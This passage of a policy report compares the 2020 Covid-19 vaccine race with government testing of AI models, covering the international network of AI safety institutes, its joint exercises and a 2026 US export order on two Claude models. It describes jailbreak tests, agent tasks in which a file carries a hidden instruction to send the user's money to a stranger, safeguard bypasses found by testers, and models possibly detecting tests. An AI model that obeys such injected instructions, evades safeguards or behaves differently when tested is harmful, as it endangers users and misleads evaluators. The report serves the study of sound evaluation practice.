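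A House of Representatives committee wants to go much further. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Select Committee Releases Prescription America* (2026), published on 23 November, recommends restricting Chinese trial data in general, banning data from military hospitals and Xinjiang, and pressing the ICH to suspend China. These proposals are not law, as IANS's *US House panel seeks curbs on Chinese drug-trial data* (2026) notes. The committee alleges that an investigator at a military hospital in Beijing twice blocked FDA inspectors by requiring them to recognize China's claims over Taiwan. Five large American drugmakers have told the committee they will start no more trials at Chinese military hospitals or in Xinjiang, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Select Committee Investigation* (2026).

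Rejecting data from hospitals that refuse inspection would protect patients whatever the motive, because nobody can check those results. But suspending China from the ICH would not improve any trials, and it would remove one of China's reasons for following the common methods.

The FDA's most recent decision on a prominent Chinese drug did not depend on the drug's origin. On 15 November it rejected ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug from the Chinese company Akeso and its American partner Summit. Gardner (2026) explains in *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug* that the drug delayed the disease's progression by more than two months but had not initially been shown to extend life.

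Competition is also pushing countries to speed up drug development. *HHS, responding to China's rise, moves to fast-track early drug research* (Gardner, 2026) describes reforms the American health department announced in June to bring early trials back from overseas. BioSpace reports that the reforms could shorten early development by up to a year. The FDA has also proposed halving its application fee for drugs with an early trial in the United States. China has its own new pathway for quicker access to advanced therapies, according to *Amid a flurry of biotech deals* (Bilodeau, 2026). It is too soon to know whether these changes only remove paperwork or put volunteers at greater risk. But patients do gain something when a competitor moves faster. The Star's *'Saved my mum's life'* (2026) describes Americans who travelled to buy a Chinese lung cancer drug before it went on sale in the United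 States.

### Registration after 76 people

On 11 August 2020 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had registered the world's first Covid-19 vaccine. Its name, Sputnik V, recalled the satellite that the Soviet Union put into space before the United States launched one. The Gamaleya Institute, a state laboratory, had tested the vaccine in 76 people and had not begun phase 3 trials. An association of companies that run clinical trials in Russia had asked the health ministry to delay registration.

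China had moved even earlier, with less publicity. In June it allowed its armed forces to use a vaccine from CanSino, and in July it authorized emergency use of vaccines from Sinopharm and Sinovac for groups such as medical workers and border staff. About a million people had received Sinopharm's vaccines by November, before any phase 3 results.

President Trump wanted an American vaccine before the election on 3 November. The FDA's conduct that year gave reason to doubt that it would resist him. In March it had authorized the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 on thin evidence, and in June it had to revoke the authorization. In August its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, exaggerated the benefit of treatment with blood plasma from recovered patients and apologized the next day. The share of Americans who said they would take a vaccine fell from 72% in May to 51% in September, according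 to the Pew Research Center.

On 8 September nine companies published a pledge to apply for approval or emergency authorization only after a phase 3 trial had shown their vaccine was safe and effective. They were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GSK, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi. Competitors rarely promise together not to take shortcuts, and the pledge made it harder for a politician to ask one of them to take one.

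The FDA had said in June that a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases. It now also wanted a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose, so at least half the participants had to reach two months. Serious side effects of vaccines usually appear within about six weeks, and with a shorter wait, regulators could also have mistaken a brief burst of immunity for lasting protection. The White House held up the guidance. On 6 October the FDA published the requirement anyway, in briefing papers for its outside advisers, and then issued the guidance, which Trump called a political hit job.

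The rule prevented an authorization before the election. Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November and applied on 20 November, once it had followed participants for long enough. Britain authorized the vaccine on 2 December and the FDA on 11 December. Allies were competing as well, and a British minister boasted that his country was faster because it was better. The British regulator had seen the same phase 3 results as the FDA, but it saved time by reading the data as they came in. The FDA took longer partly because it reanalysed the data itself.

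### How the vaccines turned out

Researchers calculate a vaccine's efficacy by comparing the rates of illness in the vaccine and placebo groups. In Pfizer's trial, 8 people fell ill in the vaccine group and 162 in a placebo group of about the same size, so efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95%. In Sputnik V's phase 3 trial, 16 of 14,964 vaccinated people and 62 of 4,902 placebo recipients fell ill. The rates are 0.11% and 1.26%, which gives an efficacy of about 92%.

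| Vaccine | First authorized for use | Phase 3 results by then? | Efficacy against symptoms in trials | World Health Organization emergency listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CanSino | China (military), June 2020 | No | 58% | May 2022 |
| Sinopharm (Beijing) | China, July 2020 | No | 78% | May 2021 |
| Sinovac | China, July 2020 | No | 51% in Brazil, 84% in Turkey | June 2021 |
| Sputnik V | Russia, August 2020 | No | 92% | None |
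| Pfizer–BioNTech | Britain, December 2020 | Yes | 95% | December 2020 |
| Moderna | United States, December 2020 | Yes | 94% | April 2021 |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the trials studied different groups of people and counted illness differently. Sinovac's Brazilian trial followed health workers with heavy exposure and included very mild cases. Hong Kong offers a fairer comparison, since it used both Sinovac's vaccine and BioNTech's. McMenamin and colleagues found in 2022 that, among people there aged 60 and over, two doses of Sinovac's vaccine were 70% effective against severe illness and death, compared with 89% for BioNTech's. After three doses, both were about 98% effective. Mainland China never approved BioNTech's vaccine for general use, so fragmentation left many older people there with less protection than they could have had from the same number of doses.

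Russia's vaccine apparently worked, but the gamble could easily have failed. Merck, which had signed the pledge, abandoned both its candidates in January 2021 because early trials showed a weak immune response. CureVac, a German company, reached phase 3 and found an efficacy of only 48%. Russia also gained little time, since Moscow began mass vaccination on 5 December 2020, three days before Britain.

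The early registration also left doubts that persisted despite good results. Independent scientists found inconsistencies in Sputnik V's published data and could not get the underlying records. Brazil's regulator refused to allow imports in April 2021, citing a possible manufacturing fault that Gamaleya denied. Inspectors from the World Health Organization (WHO) found problems at a Russian filling plant that summer, and the WHO postponed a further visit after Russia invaded Ukraine. The WHO never listed the vaccine. In early 2021, 62% of Russians surveyed by the Levada Center, an independent pollster, said they were unwilling to take it. Distrust of the state had many causes, but registering the vaccine after testing it on 76 people probably made it worse.

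Rivals also attacked each other's products, often dishonestly. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had used fake social media accounts to discredit Sinovac's vaccine in the Philippines, where few others were available at the time. Russian accounts spread rumours about Pfizer's vaccine. These campaigns frightened people but exposed no real faults, which weakens the argument that blocs will police each other.

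Ordinary safety monitoring revealed real faults. In March 2021 several European countries noticed dangerous blood clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine, at a rate of roughly one in 100,000, too rare for any trial to have detected. American officials therefore knew what to look for, and in April they paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which uses a similar design, after six cases in about seven million doses.

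### Why some regulators held firm

Regulators' independence explains part of the difference. Russia's health ministry oversaw the institute that made Sputnik V and also registered the vaccine, while a state investment fund financed it and sold it abroad. The Chinese state owns Sinopharm. In the United States, Peter Marks, the career scientist who led the FDA's vaccine work, told Reuters in August 2020 that he would resign if the government approved an unproven vaccine. The FDA was not always this independent, as the hydroxychloroquine episode shows. It stayed independent on vaccines partly because its outside advisers met in public and any shortcut would have been obvious.

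Reputation mattered to companies as well as officials. Pfizer and Merck sell hundreds of products to the same doctors year after year, and a harmful vaccine would have damaged the reputation of all of them. Public confidence was also so low by September that most people might have refused a vaccine without convincing evidence.

Fear of lawsuits may discipline companies in normal times, but it cannot explain the pledge. American law shielded vaccine makers from almost all lawsuits over Covid-19 vaccines, and they still waited for phase 3 results.

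Foreign buyers led the Chinese companies to improve their testing after China had loosened its rules. China had so few infections that Sinopharm and Sinovac had to run their large trials abroad, in countries such as Brazil, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. In January 2021 Sinovac's Brazilian partner announced an efficacy of 78%, but pressure from scientists and the regulator forced it to publish the full result of about 50%. The companies also opened their factories and data to inspectors to get a WHO listing, which the international vaccine fund COVAX required. Russia sold directly to dozens of governments that did not insist on a listing, so it had less reason to satisfy the inspectors.

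The race was also less desperate than the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Several companies could win because governments were buying from every plausible supplier, and Moderna did very well even though it came second. Public money also saved time that companies would otherwise have saved by cutting safety work. The American government paid companies to start phase 3 preparations before earlier phases ended and to manufacture doses that they would have thrown away if the vaccine failed. In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan finds that faster approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The American and British vaccines show that much of this speed was possible without skipping phase 3.

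### What AI lacks

A company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, but developers in most countries can release an AI model without approval. The FDA could enforce its two-month rule by withholding authorization until a company met it. An AI testing body that cannot block a release has to rely on persuasion, and its findings may arrive after millions of people have started using the model.

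Medicine also has an agreed measure of success. Even people who distrusted Pfizer could see what 162 cases against 8 meant. No comparable number exists for the safety of a frontier model. The 3/n rule does not apply to models either, because it assumes that future patients resemble those in the trial. People who want to misuse a model search for requests that get past its safeguards, so 20,000 harmless conversations provide little assurance that the next one will be harmless.

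A bad vaccine usually harms the people who take it, and governments have to answer to those people's families. An AI model that helps someone attack a foreign power company harms people who never used it and cannot vote in the country that allowed the model. Governments therefore have less reason to hold back a risky model than a risky vaccine.

AI companies have reputations to protect, and some of their customers demand evidence of safety. But AI has no equivalent of the WHO's list, which a health ministry with few experts could rely on when choosing between an American and a Chinese product. Government institutes have started testing models together, which might eventually lead to such a list, but it would work only if buyers refused products that were not on it.

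The two-month rule was easier for companies to accept because it applied to all those seeking to sell a vaccine in the United States, so it did not change their order. Russia and China were not bound by the rule and began vaccinating first, which the United States could tolerate because a Russian vaccination campaign did Americans no harm. American officials are much more worried about China finishing first in AI, so a similar delay would be harder to defend even if it lasted only two months.

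## The international network of AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods for testing them. The institutes that test models together belong to a network that ten governments launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Unlike drug regulators, most of these institutes cannot keep a product off the market, and they can examine it before release only if its developer agrees.

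The network grew out of a statement of intent that several governments released at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, according to Australia's Department of Industry (2025). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China signed a declaration on AI safety at an earlier summit in Britain, but it did not sign the Seoul statement and has never joined the network. At least seven of the ten members later signed the Pax Silica declaration, so the network now operates mostly within the American bloc.

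### Which institutes can insist on seeing a model

| Member | Institute and host | How it gets access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, in the science and technology ministry | Company consent |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in NIST | Company consent, through written agreements |
| European Union | AI Office, in the European Commission | Legal power over models on the EU market, otherwise consent |
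| Japan | AI Safety Institute, in a government IT agency | Company consent |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, at Nanyang Technological University | Company consent |

Only the EU's AI Office can compel a developer to give it access to a model. Under the AI Act, it first demands documents. If these do not show whether the developer is complying, or if the office suspects a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, it can demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office gained these powers in August 2026, and there is no public sign that it has demanded access to a model yet. The powers cover models that companies offer in Europe, so their force depends on how much a developer wants to sell there.

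The American centre, CAISI, relies on agreements with AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

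The new agreements allow testing before and after release, and developers may hand over versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). These versions help testers because safeguards can hide a model's abilities. A model that refuses to explain how to break into a power company's network may still be able to, and somebody may eventually get past the refusal.

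In June 2026 President Trump created a second route by executive order. Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it, and the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA are in charge, while NIST has only a consulting role. Tanner and colleagues were unsure whether this access would feed into CAISI's tests or run alongside them.

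In August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). It had still not published the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Other members of the network have not seen the framework, so they cannot compare their methods with it.

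Voluntary testing has worked better than one might expect, since five of the leading American developers have agreed to it. But each company can still decide which version of a model to provide and how long the testers get. An American export order cut off foreign access to two Claude models in June 2026, so a foreign institute may also need the American government's permission.

### The first exercise: one model, three scores

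Shortly before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They used old, easy public tests because they wanted to compare their methods. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the exercise.

On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first measured the model's accuracy at 89.9%, and the United States measured it at 96.4%. The teams exchanged code, read each other's logs, and found that they had set different limits on how long the model could reason and that their software extracted its final answer differently. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Britain's was 94.8%.

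Singapore's first score was partly the result of a mistake, which was discovered because someone else had run the same test. The scores differed even more on the second test, SQuAD2.0, though nobody had made a mistake. In that test, the model is given a passage and questions about it, some of which can't be answered from the passage. The three institutes deliberately worded their instructions differently.

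| Institute | Instructions to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Basic, no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic, with four examples | 77.5 |
| United States | Detailed, no examples, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

The scoring method helps explain how instructions can make such a difference. The score for each answer is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer) with recall (the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave):

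F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "San Francisco". A model that replies "San Francisco" scores 1. A model that replies "They first met in San Francisco" has a recall of 1, but only two of its six words match, so its precision is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.5, even though it understood the passage equally well. If an institute tells a model to answer in as few words as possible, the score can rise without the model getting better at reading. Step-by-step reasoning can also improve the answers themselves, and the institutes did not determine how much each change contributed.

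The British and American results differed by 9.4 points, although their margins of error were 0.4 and 0.3 points. Those margins covered chance variation within one test set-up, not differences between set-ups. If a law required extra precautions for any model that scored above 80, Llama would have needed them under the American result but not the British one.

Which score is better depends on the purpose. An institute that wants to know whether a model could help a criminal should try hard to get the model's best performance, since the criminal will too. A hospital choosing a model to answer its staff's ordinary questions may learn more from a score obtained with basic instructions.

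The Americans ran a third test, in fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. This result gave the network's members a reason to keep working together, because no institute has native speakers of all these languages.

### The second exercise: ten languages

Singapore led the second exercise, whose report first appeared in June 2025. Nine members took part, all except the United States. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages from English to Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some were requests for help with crimes, privacy breaches or copyright violations, and others were jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Human reviewers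 decided whether each reply was acceptable.

On average, 85.1% of one model's replies were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not identify which model had which score. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, and the gap was never much more than 10–15%. Jailbreak attempts drew unacceptable replies most often. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of them. On privacy, however, the models scored about 8 and 14 points lower in English than in their best other language.

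The institutes also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human reviewers, who are slow and expensive. A third model marked the same replies, and its marks differed from the humans' on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. It often wrongly accepted replies that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and wanted to run a DNA test on it. The tested model mentioned legal concerns but also explained what the test required. The AI judge accepted the reply because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it.

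Some disagreements came from differences in national law. Canadian reviewers pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* tested nothing in Canada, where the copyright has expired. Members can share a procedure and still reach different verdicts, as with the ICH's guidelines for drug trials.

### The third exercise: agents

In July 2025 the same nine members published a test of agents, AI systems that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the test's two parts.

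Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models, acting as agents with simulated tools, attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, and an agent passed by refusing. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent passed these by ignoring the instruction.

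The average pass rates were about 46% for one model and 23% for the other, far below those in the previous exercise. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks had changed. The rates also mix safety with competence, since an agent could fail the test by not completing innocent tasks. In the English-language tests, agents failed about 30% of innocent tasks this way.

The Farsi results show that such a number can mislead. Both models did better in Farsi than in English when the user was innocent, even if there was a hidden instruction. The Canadian institute suspected that they were just worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves. AI judges were also less reliable when evaluating agents. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with human reviewers on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%.

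Britain led the hacking part of the joint testing exercise. Its institute ran the tests with Australia's institute and the EU's AI Office (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Two open-weight models attempted 119 hacking puzzles ten times each, and the institutes changed one setting at a time to see how each one affected the results.

Most settings made little difference. Doubling the amount of text the models could process hardly helped. When the institutes took away a tool for running one programming language, the models usually managed to run it through another tool. Making the output more random lowered one model's success rate and barely affected the other's. (The report's closing recommendations swap the two models' names.) The choice of puzzles mattered far more, since both models solved over half of the easier set in most conditions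 and only about a tenth of the harder one.

Chance also affected the results. On the easier set, the two models solved 57% and 49% of the puzzles in some attempts but not others. A single run could therefore have given a very different picture of which puzzles a model can solve. Most of the results in the second exercise came from a single run.

The institutes also found faults in their own test. The instructions for one puzzle referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which ruined four of ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of technical trouble in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Such errors are worrying in a test of dangerous abilities because they make a model look less capable than it is.

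After the pilot, the members did not publish scores from several institutes side by side. The main disagreements recorded in the later exercises were between humans and AI judges, or between reviewers of the same reply.

### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the network published a list of eight points of consensus and five open questions, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. (AISI is the abbreviation for the British institute.) Members agree that testers should do the following:

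- decide what they want to find out before they start
- publish enough detail for others to repeat the test
- fit the instructions and settings to its purpose
- check the quality of the results
- report each test separately
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists
- state how uncertain the results are and whether they apply outside the laboratory
- consider different languages and cultures

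Most of this is ordinary scientific practice, but the pilot had shown that even three well-funded institutes could not take it for granted.

Members had not agreed on the harder questions of what to test first when money is short, how much to publish about dangerous abilities, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it. They also left open whether a test should always start from a theory of how the ability being tested could cause harm.

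The first detailed guidance followed in July, when the members met in Seoul. *Best Practice* (2026), published under the network's current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, addresses the problem that SQuAD2.0 exposed. It recommends that testers grade all answers in the same way, but lets them give different models different instructions when they want to measure the most each can do. Testers should adjust those instructions on one set of questions and report results from another, typically 20–30% of the total, that they have not looked at. The guidance also asks them to record whether safeguards were on, and to search the transcripts for cheating and for signs that the model had detected the test. Nobody yet has a good way to measure such detection when the model does not mention it.

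The guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It leaves out jailbreak testing, agents, how likely a model is to misbehave, whether using it makes a person better at a harmful task, and how to interpret the results. It therefore omits much of what a government would need to know before deciding whether a frontier model was safe to release.

Members have since addressed some of the open questions separately. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute recommends publishing enough for others to understand and trust the results, but withholding details such as test questions about biological weapons. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for more testing of complete products, because those are what people use. France's institute recommends starting with tests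 that need few resources and going deeper only if they find something, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members plan to work on agents next, but they appear to have held no further meeting or joint exercise between July and early December 2026.

### Dropping the word "safety"

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would focus on crime and national security, and leave out bias and freedom of speech. In June, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into CAISI and complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed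 the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that Britain would become the network's coordinator.

*International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (MLex, 2025) reports a change that can easily be read as a retreat. When the network launched in 2024, its members issued a joint statement on how to assess the risks of advanced AI. Fifteen months later, they could not agree on whether a test needs a theory of harm, and their first guidance presents testing mainly as a way to help businesses and governments adopt AI with confidence. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* also describes a move away from "institutional safety frameworks" towards measurement.

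On a more favourable reading, the narrower remit kept the United States in the network, because the Trump administration could defend membership of a technical body more easily than membership of one devoted to safety. The administration was hostile to the language of AI safety and to many international bodies. In January 2026 it announced that it would leave 66 of them, but it stayed in this one. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) takes credit for founding the network and says that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

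The timing only partly supports this. American officials attended the network's meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, when it still had its old name, so the name alone had not driven them away. But they were absent from the second and third exercises, and became more active around the time the name changed. CAISI hosted the December meeting in San Diego, and the July guidance builds on a NIST draft. The members probably gave up some shared work on risk to keep American expertise, but nobody can say whether the United States would otherwise have left.

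### Whether testing got worse

The institutes' work since their name changes is better evidence. The British institute has about £66 million a year, while Congress gave the American one $10 million for 2024. In December 2025, ten months after it changed its name, the British institute reported that it had tested more than 30 leading models. Its experts got past the safeguards of every system they tried. This took about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another that came out six months later.

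Some companies also changed their products after testing. In July 2025, a month after CAISI was renamed, its testers found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could have controlled its session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. It also says the British institute sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic says it rebuilt part of its safeguards because government testers found a jailbreak.

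These accounts come from the companies, which had reason to publicize repairs they had already made. They still show that voluntary testing under the new names could make products safer. The fixes were quick, so the testing created little of the conflict between safety and speed assumed in the race model. A finding that required months of retraining would strain a voluntary agreement more.

The American centre has weakened since then. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In May it had a newly appointed director, Chris Fall. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to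 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The White House had also asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

This is more serious than either change of name. The centre may still be testing models well in private, but outsiders can no longer check whether it is, and its partners cannot learn from results they do not see. A tester who finds problems with an American model also lacks the protection that public advisory meetings gave the FDA's staff in 2020.

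### Whether the network raises standards

The network has improved its members' testing. It helped Singapore find an error in its mathematics score and let institutes check safeguards in languages their staff don't speak. Smaller members have also contributed. Kenya, for example, wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise.

There is less evidence that the network itself has made any product safer. Its exercises used models that were already public or unnamed, and no developer seems to have announced a change because of them. The repairs to ChatGPT Agent came from separate arrangements between OpenAI and two governments. The network helps government testers improve their methods, but it does not get them access to models.

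The network has not made any rule stricter, because it has no power to write rules. Its methods could still acquire legal force through the EU. The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act calls for evidence that developers' tests are valid and reproducible. A developer that has to satisfy the AI Office would have a good reason to follow guidance that the office helped write, and might then use the same tests everywhere. This small Brussels effect would depend on the AI Office enforcing the code.

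Institutes that use the same questions and software will tend to miss the same faults, as the bodies that approved Dual EC did. The network's guidance relies heavily on NIST, as those bodies did, but it is public, and nobody has suggested that it hides a flaw. The pilot was informative because three teams tested one model separately and then compared their findings. Repeating that with a current frontier model would probably teach the members more than another guidance document.

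Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a July 2026 forum of officials and experts wanted independent testers beyond the government institutes. Companies have started to give such testers access, but Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that access does not guarantee useful results.

### Models from outside the network

The network's members have published no joint exercise with a Chinese institute. They have tested models in Mandarin and Cantonese, but none of the three models they have named is Chinese. Contact with China happens through individual scientists and other forums. Chinese experts have advised on the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence, and researchers from China and the United States met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on research priorities. In July 2026 a Chinese government research academy launched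 an international initiative for sharing tests and testing resources, so there may soon be two groups working on the same problems.

Many Chinese models are open-weight, so the network can study them without China's permission. Testers can strip out the safeguards and run the models as often as they like, which gives them more freedom than they have with most American frontier models. CAISI has already published tests of Chinese models on its own. Testers still need to be careful about the set-up because, according to the network's guidance, the same model can perform differently depending on which company runs it.

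Downloading a model does not reveal how its developer trained it, what the developer's own tests found, or what unreleased models the developer uses internally. This access may also shrink. Participants in the July forum noticed that Chinese companies were becoming less open under commercial pressure and releasing models in stages. If these companies withhold their best models, foreign institutes will need their consent to test them, and the network has no agreement with any of the companies.

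Faults in open-weight models are also harder to fix. OpenAI could repair ChatGPT Agent for every user at once because the product runs on computers the company controls. A Chinese developer that believed a foreign institute's warning could fix its next open-weight release but not the copies already in use.

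## The US export order on two Claude models, June 2026

For 18 days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners, including foreign government testers, from using two new Claude models made by Anthropic without a licence. The Trump administration had mostly opposed AI regulation until then, so the order is a good test of whether rivalry loosens or tightens safety rules.

### From release to reversal

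Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5. When separate AI systems called classifiers detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model usually answered instead of Fable 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards against hacking requests, and Anthropic gave access to it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organizations that use such models to find and fix flaws in important software. In its launch announcement, Anthropic called Mythos 5 the strongest model in the world for cybersecurity.

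On the afternoon of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reported that the company would need a licence to provide either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it. The government acted because it had learned that Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios.

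The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company was switching off both models for all customers. The company later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | Members of Project Glasswing, including some abroad |
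| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| 1 July | The general public | Approved US organizations |

The order was a new and legally risky use of export controls. American controls on AI had mainly covered chips and other hardware (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends and receives text but never receives the model itself. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that this kind of remote use was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that the order applied to foreigners of every nationality, although it relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users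 in countries such as China and Russia. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued.

Three days after the lawsuit, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved institutions and their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

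### What the order did to testing and repair

The order probably sped up one repair, a new classifier to block the reported bypass. Anthropic could not sell its best model until it satisfied the government, and it trained the classifier within 18 days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks over 99% of attempts at the bypass. But it also blocks more harmless programming requests.

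The repair probably did not remove much danger. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order did not cover, could do everything described in the Amazon report. The company also says that CAISI, the American testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government's letter gave no technical details with which to check the government's case.

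The order also shut out foreign testers. Its wording covered every foreign government, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) lists foreign AI safety institutes among those whose access it restricted, though it doesn't name any. Excluding Britain's institute was especially awkward because it had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. It had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful uses, and had got further than any other outside tester in Anthropic's launch announcement. The British government asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to TNW's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

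European members of Project Glasswing and NATO also lost access to Mythos 5. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that more than 170 technology executives protested in an open letter that the order took the strongest tools away from people who defend computer systems. American defenders lost Mythos 5 too, but many got it back after two weeks. European banks had no access to lose, because Anthropic had not given any of them a Mythos model. Nobody knows how many software repairs the interruption delayed.

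Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic would let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, into Project Glasswing. TNW lists ENISA among the organizations that the order cut off, but other accounts suggest that it had only been offered access when the order came. After the delay, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, roughly 100 days after the offer.

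The order was in force for 18 of those days. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* also attributes the delay to months of bargaining over the terms of access. After the order ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on which foreign partners could have Mythos 5. The US government therefore probably accounted for more than 18 days of the delay, though nobody outside the talks can say how many more.

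### The "trusted partners" proposal

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in the French resort of Évian three days after the order. Delegates discussed with Lutnick a plan to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies (Reuters, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). Sources who spoke to The National (2026) described the plan as a way to keep China from catching up. President Macron said nobody would buy American AI if they feared that it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, 2026).

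The leaders also discussed common standards for companies that build frontier models, and planned a ministerial meeting in September to work on them. Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) describes broad agreement at the meeting, much of it based on a shared fear of China. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum on how to test models. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, warned that American companies could become impossible to challenge abroad by owning and enforcing the standards. Mensch competes with those companies, but his worry resembles the one ISO's members had after Dual EC.

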